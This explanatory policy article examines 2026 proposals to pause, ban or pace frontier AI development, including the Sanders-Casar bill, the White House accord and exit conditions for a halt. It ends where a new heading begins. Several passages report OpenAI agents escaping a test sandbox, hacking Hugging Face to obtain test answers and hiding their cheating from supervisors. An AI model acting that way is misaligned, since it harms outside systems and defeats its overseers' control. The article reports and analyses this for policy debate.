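# Pausing AI development to set binding rules: the proposals, the institutions and the obstacles

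## What does it mean to pause first and set binding standards afterwards?

Pausing AI development first and setting binding standards afterwards means that a government, or a group of governments acting together, halts some defined part of the work on the most capable AI systems until enforceable safety rules are in place. With most technologies, companies build and sell a product first, and lawmakers write rules after problems appear, while sales continue. As of early December 2026, the US Congress had passed neither a pause nor a federal safety law for the most capable AI systems.

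The proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated jobs, such as writing software or summarising a contract, and companies increasingly run such models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In the United States the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be unremarkable today, so any law needs a test for which models it covers.

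A rule can apply when a model is trained, used inside the company or released. Training takes weeks or months on large numbers of specialised chips, and a rule might require a permit before it begins. Staff then test the model and use it inside the company, often to work on software for its successor. A rule at this stage might keep the unreleased model off the internet. Before customers get access, a rule might require an outside test. Regulators can learn most at release, because they have a finished product to examine, but by then the company may have been using the model internally for months. Current US policy concentrates on release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 setting up a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release.

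People in this debate often use "pause", "ban" and "pacing" loosely. A pause is a temporary halt to some defined part of development. An open letter of 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A ban has no set end date, as in the bill of September 2026 to outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities in nearly all domains. Pacing means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it. Ordinary regulation sets conditions on development but doesn't limit its speed. California, for example, passed a law on audit standards in September 2026, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety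 agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026).

Pauses, bans and licensing can have the same effect in practice. If nobody can meet a pause's exit condition (the test for lifting it), the pause will last as long as a ban. Licensing also stops work, as a moratorium would, if no developer can obtain a licence.

### Why halt before writing the rules?

Supporters of pausing first argue that if capabilities advance faster than lawmakers can write rules, a rule drafted for this year's models will take effect on next year's and may miss whatever makes the newer ones dangerous. A pause would keep the models from changing while lawmakers write the rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave an example of the problem in September 2026, though he was not arguing for a pause. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that he told journalists technological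 change and "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" the legislative solutions in an earlier report by a House task force on AI.

The case for pausing first depends not only on how fast the technology moves but also on a halt being much easier to enact than the standards. A purely voluntary pause would probably not hold. Experts quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) argued that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Pausing first therefore means quickly passing a short law to allow time for a long one. This is plausible, since an order to stop needs no agreement on what "safe" means, but the short law still has to define what stops, who checks and when the halt ends.

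A pause also helps only if somebody uses the time well. Amodei thinks nobody could have done so in 2023, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He likens studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models give researchers a great deal to work with, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Amodei takes this as a reason for pacing development, and it does fit poorly with a long halt to training. If researchers learn about risks mainly from new models, they will learn less once new models stop arriving, although the existing ones would keep them busy for some time.

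Opponents object to what a pause would sacrifice. Amodei concedes that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Trump goes much further. He treats AI as a race with China that has no second place, and on 29 September 2026 he promised never to "stifle" its growth, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

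### Why the question became urgent in 2026

AI systems began to do a growing share of AI research. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, possibly faster than people can follow. Nolan reports that in June 2026 Anthropic published research arguing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase. By September Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly for this reason. Amodei has inside knowledge but also a large commercial stake, and outsiders find the speed-up hard to measure. Still, if the claim is even roughly right, AI's contribution to its own development widens the gap between capabilities and rules.

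In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped a controlled environment during a test and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that the attack involved "tens of thousands of automated actions".

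One of the models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. Amodei grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended) might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure. The July breach cannot confirm that forecast, but it did show that a leading developer could lose control of agents during its own safety testing. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents of their own.

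Within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

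### What makes a standard binding

A standard binds a developer when the law requires compliance and sets a consequence for failing to comply, such as a fine or a court order. The clearest example is a statute, which a legislature passes and courts apply to every company within its scope, including those that lobbied against it.

Statutes tend to leave the details to agencies, which supply them through rulemaking. In the United States, an agency typically publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and issues a final rule, which companies must obey much as they obey a statute. But the agency has only the power Congress gives it, and a court can strike down the rule if it finds that the agency exceeded that power.

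Private bodies write much of the technical detail. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a code for boilers and pressure vessels, which became compulsory only where governments wrote it into their safety laws. A law can oblige companies to follow a technical standard or, more weakly, presume that a company which follows it has met some broader legal duty. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes one standard that an AI law could refer to, a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms. The framework is binding only if a law or a contract refers to it.

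A treaty binds the states that join it and generally reaches companies through national law. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the US Congress then put limits on American firms through the Clean Air Act. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, cites the protocol as a precedent, alongside the agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The speaker says states have done similar things "to some extent" but cautions that this does not make the proposal a normal one.

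Presidential action is harder to classify. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can impose duties on companies only where the president already has the legal power to do so. The next president can also cancel it, as Trump did with Joe Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. Where the president does have the power, he can act quickly. In mid-2026, Nolan reports, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. The administration imposed these restrictions with few rules and little transparency. They had legal force but hardly any standard behind them, and a developer in that position has no clear way of knowing what would end the delay.

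A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no authority can enforce as law. The Biden administration collected such promises from seven leading AI companies in July 2023 and from a second group that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). A company can even promise to pause. OpenAI pledged in its safety policy to stop development if a model reached the highest risk tier, "critical", until the company had better controls. After the July breach, several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed that line. OpenAI itself decided whether the pledge applied, and according to Nolan, it had not confirmed by 29 July whether the line had been crossed.

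### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a document that reads much like a safety standard but has no legal force. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" in the document's title refers to AI in general, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out; it is Trump's preferred name for the technology.

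The text runs to one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls and audits that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
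2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they identify.

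This is a sensible list of good practice, and it covers training, which a review before release does not. It is less clear how much the list changes. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Deutscher adds that existing guardrails do not always work, since the model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed an internal mechanism for isolating it from the web.

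Trump told reporters that the companies understood they "have to self-police" and that the accord was "morally binding", which effectively concedes that it is not legally binding. Any force it has comes from six executives having signed it in public, next to the president, and from the embarrassment of being caught in a breach. Trump also floated a board of about ten people to watch over the industry, but Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), in the trade publication Human Resources Director, noted that the accord names no auditors.

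If a signatory dismissed its external auditor after a bad report and carried on training, no agency could fine it under the accord, no court could order it to reinstate the auditor, and no official could stop the training run or withdraw the model because of the dismissal. Outsiders might not find out, since the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, welcomed the idea of independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency.

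Other laws still apply to the signatories. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The suit rests on a California statute against computer fraud. A company that lied to customers about its controls could also face a charge of deceptive business practice. Neither claim would be for breaking the accord itself. The Trump adviser David Sacks relies on laws of this kind, arguing that they would punish companies for neglect. Safety advocates reply, The News International reports, that such laws can be used only after the damage is done. This reply is strongest for the harms that worry Amodei most, because a later judgment against the company would repair little.

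Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the accord as a start, and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law. Congress or an agency would then have to decide several things the accord doesn't specify, including which models the law covers, who qualifies as an auditor, what result counts as a failure, and what happens to a company that fails. For now that work falls to the signatories, who agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

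## What would a pause stop, and what would end it?

A law that halts AI development has to specify what stops, who must stop, what triggers the halt, how long it lasts and what ends it. Campaigners and legislators have given very different answers since 2023, and they differ most on what should end the halt.

Five proposals cover most of the range of proposals for a pause or ban. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the open letter of March 2023 and, in October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition. PauseAI, a protest movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, wants a binding international treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on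 23 September 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, published a plan on 7 December 2026 that includes an immediate pause.

| Proposal | What stops | Who must stop | What starts the halt | How long it lasts | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (March 2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | Agreement among laboratories, or failing that a government moratorium | At least six months | None beyond the six months |
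| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | Developers worldwide | A treaty | No fixed term | Developers can guarantee safety, and the systems stay under democratic control |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Not specified | No fixed term | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
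| Sanders-Casar bill, pause | Development of systems trained on 10^25 or more operations | Developers under US law | Passage of the bill | No fixed term | A new federal department has its full staff and has set clear rules |
| Sanders-Casar bill, ban | Superintelligence, and any system with a "precursor" trait | Any person or company under US law | Passage of the bill | Permanent for superintelligence | None |
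| Slotkin plan (December 2026) | Development of the most advanced models, new data centres, sales of powerful chips to China | Developers, data-centre builders and chip sellers | Immediate action by the government | Not given in the written announcement | Not given in the written announcement |

### Training runs and data centres

The 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but would have let them keep selling the models they already had. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable", and for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if companies couldn't arrange a pause quickly. Sanders's staff later quoted those lines in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a separate bill. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading developer paused.

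There was no agreed way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so the leading developer might not have had to change its plans for much of a six-month pause.

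The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would cover systems trained on 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) or more operations, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly twice that, so the threshold is close to the one in the 2023 letter. A practical advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can work out before a training run whether the law applies.

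But a pause would not stop progress altogether. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute leaves developers free to improve their data and algorithms, so models under the cap would keep getting better. During the pause, a developer could make a model trained with just under 10^25 operations as good as an earlier one trained with well over that amount. The pause would still rule out the largest training runs, which would probably produce the biggest surprises, but it would restrict progress less than most people imagine when they hear the word.

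Popli (2026) reports in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* that Senator Slotkin wants to stop construction of new data centres and sales of powerful chips to China, as well as development of the most advanced models. Officials can spot a building site far more easily than a training run. But a construction halt alone would still let developers train new models in existing data centres, and it would also block capacity that hospitals and banks would have used.

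Slotkin has published little in writing about how the pause would work. McNamara (2026), in *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*, summarises a package that also includes an AI Bill of Rights. The senator's post, *Now is the moment for action* (Slotkin, 2026), is a few sentences introducing a ten-minute video. In the post, she demands guardrails "Now. Not in a year or two" and does not define "most advanced".

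### What would start the halt

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the pause would begin at once, regardless of what any model could do. Several companies have instead promised to halt if a model becomes too dangerous for its safeguards. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders collected these promises in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (3 September 2026). Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development" in such a case, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The bill's sponsors complain that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back up these promises.

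A halt of this kind is attractive because it imposes no burden until it is needed. Its weakness is that the company tests its own product and interprets the result, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A legislature could keep the trigger and have somebody else run the test, but the law would have no effect until the tests and testers were in place.

Some company leaders have said their support for a halt depends on what their competitors do. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders reports in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did. If everyone takes this position, no one will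 pause first. A national law would solve this problem among American companies by stopping them all on the same day, but it would not solve it between countries.

### How the bill defines superintelligence

The sponsors changed their main definition within three weeks. The summary they released on 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covered systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Stan reports that the text introduced on 23 September refers to a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

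That narrows the scope considerably. A model that equals people at a broad range of tasks arguably exists already, whereas beating them at most tasks is a more demanding standard, though still vague. The bill would have to specify whether the model must beat the average adult or the best specialist, and how to count domains.

A system also qualifies, whatever its general ability, if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Regulators cannot test for that directly, so they would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers, and the bill lists such abilities.

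Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and names six. The first is a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development", and another is hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any one of the six, and deployment includes use inside the company.

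### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that it would, citing the sponsors' own words. In their September press release, the sponsors described today's models as able to do two things on the list: "automate research to build smarter AI" and get round restrictions to hack into computers.

Other evidence supports this. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In November, Reason notes, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. The bill's wording is "automate or greatly accelerate", and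 a quarter of the work is a lot of automation, even if one could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

OpenAI's agents showed two more traits in the July breach when they hacked Hugging Face and, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors. On a plain reading, then, the ban would cover leading systems already in use, as Reason says.

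Casar responded, according to Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. He is right about the many smaller and more specialised systems that show none of the six traits. For frontier models, a supporter could accept Reason's point, since the bill is meant to stop them. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build such models, endorsing the bill.

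This answer works better for the pause than for the ban, because the pause has an exit condition and the precursor ban has none that has been reported. After the new department opened, a company with a federal charter to build advanced AI might still commit a crime by possessing a model with a single listed trait. Reason also reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, and that prison terms could reach 20 years.

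One remedy, described in the sponsors' summary, is for the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. This might be feasible for some of them, such as detailed knowledge of pathogens. It is hard to see how it would work for the first trait, because AI research consists largely of writing software, so a model that writes excellent software will speed it up. A legislator who wanted to keep the ban could apply it only to new systems, exempt holders who report their models to the department, or raise the threshold for each trait. Any of these changes would address much of Reason's objection while keeping the pause.

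### Casar's narrower ban

In early November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November he proposed a "skinny bill" on that subject alone, which he thought might even attract Republican votes. It would apply "until we have better control on the situation", so he seems to have had in mind a halt with a loose exit condition.

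Asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. If the skinny bill used the first precursor trait as its definition, its wording would be narrower, but it would still cover the main products of every leading laboratory.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests regulating "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves in a closed loop without people. He calls this a "much more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds". He distinguishes it from handing tasks to an AI and from automating a whole process, and he doubts that Anthropic's figures mean an explosion of progress is near. In his view, humans still do the essential work between tasks, and this bottleneck helps them stay in control. He thinks they could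 lose control if full self-improvement removed that role.

A ban on the closed loop would leave today's coding agents legal. Anthropic's own chart still shows zero at its highest level of automation, which Narayanan takes to mean full autonomy on individual tasks. But the ban would take effect late, because a laboratory whose AI did nearly all the research would remain within the law as long as people kept some part in it. A company could also keep a person in the loop who approved everything without reading it. Legislators would have to define how much human understanding counts as oversight, which is difficult but would give inspectors something to watch for, unlike the phrase "could lead to superintelligence".

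### Could anyone meet the exit conditions?

Finke's paper is one of the few to examine endings in detail. It imagines an agreement between China and the NATO countries that caps training compute, and asks what should allow the cap to rise. Finke judges each possible condition on four criteria:

- accuracy, meaning whether the condition tracks the real danger, even when people try to game it;
- verifiability, meaning whether everyone can tell when somebody has met it;
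- sovereignty, meaning how much freedom states keep;
- precedent in earlier treaties.

The first two apply equally to a national law, and they tend to conflict. A calendar date is easy to verify but unrelated to safety. Scientific progress is related to safety, but people will disagree about when there has been enough.

The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months. Its signatories also wanted independent audits before training, tracking of large pools of computing power and public money for safety research, but they did not make any of these a condition for resuming. The words "at least" allowed an extension, without specifying who would decide on it. Finke rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability and low on accuracy, partly because developers who expect it to expire can spend the pause preparing for a larger effort.

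The Statement on Superintelligence has the opposite problem. It would prohibit developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". These are the right kinds of conditions, but the one-sentence statement doesn't specify who would judge whether they had been met, or how. For example, it leaves open whether agreement among nine in ten experts would be enough, and whether public buy-in would require a referendum or just a favorable opinion poll.

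Finke considers appointing a council of experts, but finds that it would still be hard to decide what question they should answer. They could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, but governments might weigh the risks differently and reject the estimate. They could instead set research problems in advance, as mathematicians have done with the Millennium Prize Problems. Solutions to these problems would be easier to check than an estimate, but they might not make AI safe.

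A safety test has a similar weakness. Finke describes a case in which testers with a strong incentive to succeed spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content, and none of them managed it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the first result had been the condition for ending a pause, the pause would have ended too early.

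So the statement's prohibition would probably last indefinitely. A determined minority of scientists could withhold consensus for decades, and some advocates would be content with that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2023 that the open letter should have asked for an indefinite pause, since solving alignment might take several decades. An indefinite halt is also easier to defend when it covers only superintelligence.

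PauseAI proposes an even stricter condition. It would allow training of general AI systems only if developers could guarantee their safety, and it calls for an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. If "guarantee" means mathematical proof, the pause amounts to a ban for the foreseeable future, because Finke notes that many people in AI development think provably safe systems are out of reach. If it means passing a demanding set of tests, developers might do so within years, but passing wouldn't guarantee safety.

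The exit condition in the Sanders-Casar bill is the easiest to meet in principle. The pause would end once the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need charters to build or sell advanced AI. Finke discusses a similar arrangement, in which restrictions begin immediately and a new organisation works out the terms for relaxing them. It is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which states first committed to research, with no binding limits on emissions. Finke would instead impose limits from the start, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion did.

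However, the bill's condition for ending the pause depends on the state of the department. Officials in a hurry could hire its staff, issue thin rules and end the pause without solving any safety problem. Opponents of AI could instead prolong the pause by keeping the department from ever being "fully staffed". The president could decline to nominate a secretary, the Senate could refuse to confirm one, or Congress could withhold the money to hire staff. The pause could therefore last a year or indefinitely, depending on who held office. Setting a deadline and naming the official who certifies that the rules are ready would each reduce both risks.

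Sanders tried another formula in March 2026. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would stop construction until Congress had passed legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Congress could settle any argument about whether a law was good enough by declaring in the law itself that it met the condition. But if Congress never agreed on a law, the moratorium would stay in force. One merit of the formula is that companies that wanted to build would have a strong reason to help pass a safety law. They would also have a reason to make it as weak as possible. Finke warns that people with money at stake will work to satisfy a condition regardless of its purpose.

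Slotkin's written announcement leaves the matter open. If Congress enacted a pause without any exit condition, ending it would take a second law.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the quickest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far.

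This arrangement leans towards ending automatically, because the restrictions eventually lift if there is disagreement. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone will consider that the wrong default, while those who fear a permanent ban will find it reassuring and might sign because of it. There is little precedent to settle the argument. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none had specific criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They mostly set out how a country may leave.

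### Would the time help?

If Amodei is right that researchers could have done little with extra time in 2023 but could do a lot with it now, a pause today would be more useful than the one proposed in the open letter.

The Sanders-Casar bill would use the pause to build a regulator, but it is less helpful to research. Under the pause alone, scientists could keep studying existing models. The precursor ban, taken literally, would forbid anyone to possess models that show dangerous traits, which are the models Amodei thinks researchers should be studying. An exemption for supervised safety research would fix this, and it seems odd to leave it out.

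The policy writer Anton Leicht has raised a different worry, that development would resume from a worse position. This could happen, for example, if manufacturers kept producing chips and companies kept building data centres during the pause. Developers would then have far more computing power than before, and their first new models might be a bigger jump than any before. Better algorithms, which a compute cap doesn't stop, would add to the jump. Slotkin's halt on data centres would reduce this build-up. Finke would raise the cap in steps instead of removing it all at once, so that people can examine each new generation of models before the next. Neither measure deals with developers in countries that never paused.

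A pause would also delay benefits to the wider public. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would delay medical and scientific progress and keep prices higher for American families (ITIF, 2026). It was responding to the 3 September announcement, before the sponsors had released the bill's full text, and the bill would leave many medical uses of AI alone. Still, the public would lose more with every year the halt lasted. A six-month pause would give up little even if the fears behind it turned out to be wrong, but a pause that nobody knows how to end could give up a great deal.

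## How would slowing development differ from stopping it?

Under a slowdown, companies would keep training and releasing models, but a rule would make each step take longer. Because work would never stop, nobody would need a test for when it could restart. An authority could tighten or loosen the rule as it learned more, but someone would have to decide what pace is too fast.

People who favour pacing have very different speeds in mind. Anton Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) describes it as choosing how fast development goes, with faster progress when people are comfortable with security and slower progress when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. Dean Ball, who heads a strategy team at OpenAI, is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* as wanting a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Under Ball's version, a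 government could pace AI successfully and AI could still advance faster than it did in 2026. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

Leicht also separates pacing from safety legislation. Someone could oppose every substantive safety requirement and still want slower progress, because a slower pace gives everyone else time to react. For example, people who defend computer networks may still be dealing with Anthropic's Mythos model when an open-source equivalent comes out. Leicht suggests pacing could also suit the industry, since a government that feels it has lost control might otherwise come close to nationalising it.

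### From an option to a plan

In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made the case for being able to slow AI development in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They used company data to argue that AI was already speeding up that development. In a March poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. People still chose the goals, and their code review had become a bottleneck.

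Favaro and Clark thought the world would be better off with the option to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. They expected Anthropic to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They thought one company could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was leading.

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic's business strategy was to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while continuing to race towards it. Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who said the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic's motives are hard to judge from outside, but a warning can be correct even if the company profits from it. The poll has weaknesses, but it is at least some evidence of a speed-up.

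### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of rival AI companies published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures at publication and about 90 more shortly afterwards.

The signatories' one request was for the US government to back international work on the technical methods and forms of governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They cited the prospect of automated AI research and the competition that discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

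The signatories did not ask any company to slow down, call for a pause or endorse a bill. They also did not specify an acceptable speed or an event that should trigger a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

Because this request was modest, people with quite different views could sign the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", while Ball said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, but OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the tools, but it gives little reason to think they want to use them now.

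It also represents a small share of the workforce. Mowshowitz reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed. Almost nobody from xAI appears to have signed. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed, lists the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence among the other signatories.

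Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or large, and that nobody would begin a statement about the bridge by mentioning better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought the letter was deliberately vague, and that the vagueness was worth it because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatories.

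In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the letter's reasoning. It found empirical evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less understanding of how far automation would speed up capabilities or how dangerous that would be. It still thought some preparation was warranted, partly because disruption from AI could provoke a political backlash. That seems right, because building the tools costs little compared with using them, so building them can be justified even with considerable doubt about the risk.

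Some state lawmakers wanted the companies to go further without waiting for the federal government. On 3 September, five sponsors of state AI safety laws, from New York, Illinois and California, called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They did not see it as a replacement for legislation, but they expected AI to move faster than governments could. However, an agreement among competitors to slow down may conflict with competition law.

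### Amodei's two essays

Later in September, Dario Amodei moved from asking for the option to asking for the slowdown itself. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though "progress will still seem fast". His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with access like an employee's) a permanent place inside the company, so that others can check its promises.
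2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to check but doesn't slow anything by itself.

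In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier generally. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He repeated his September points about lost benefits and authoritarian states, and added that he believes developers can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

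Lifland is much less confident about safety. He doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. He would instead pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to seek an international agreement, and resume slowly only if that failed and China seemed determined to race. How much delay is enough therefore depends largely on how hard one thinks alignment is. A modest slowdown might prevent most of the danger if Amodei is right about that, but would only postpone it by a few months if Lifland is right.

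### A waiting period between models

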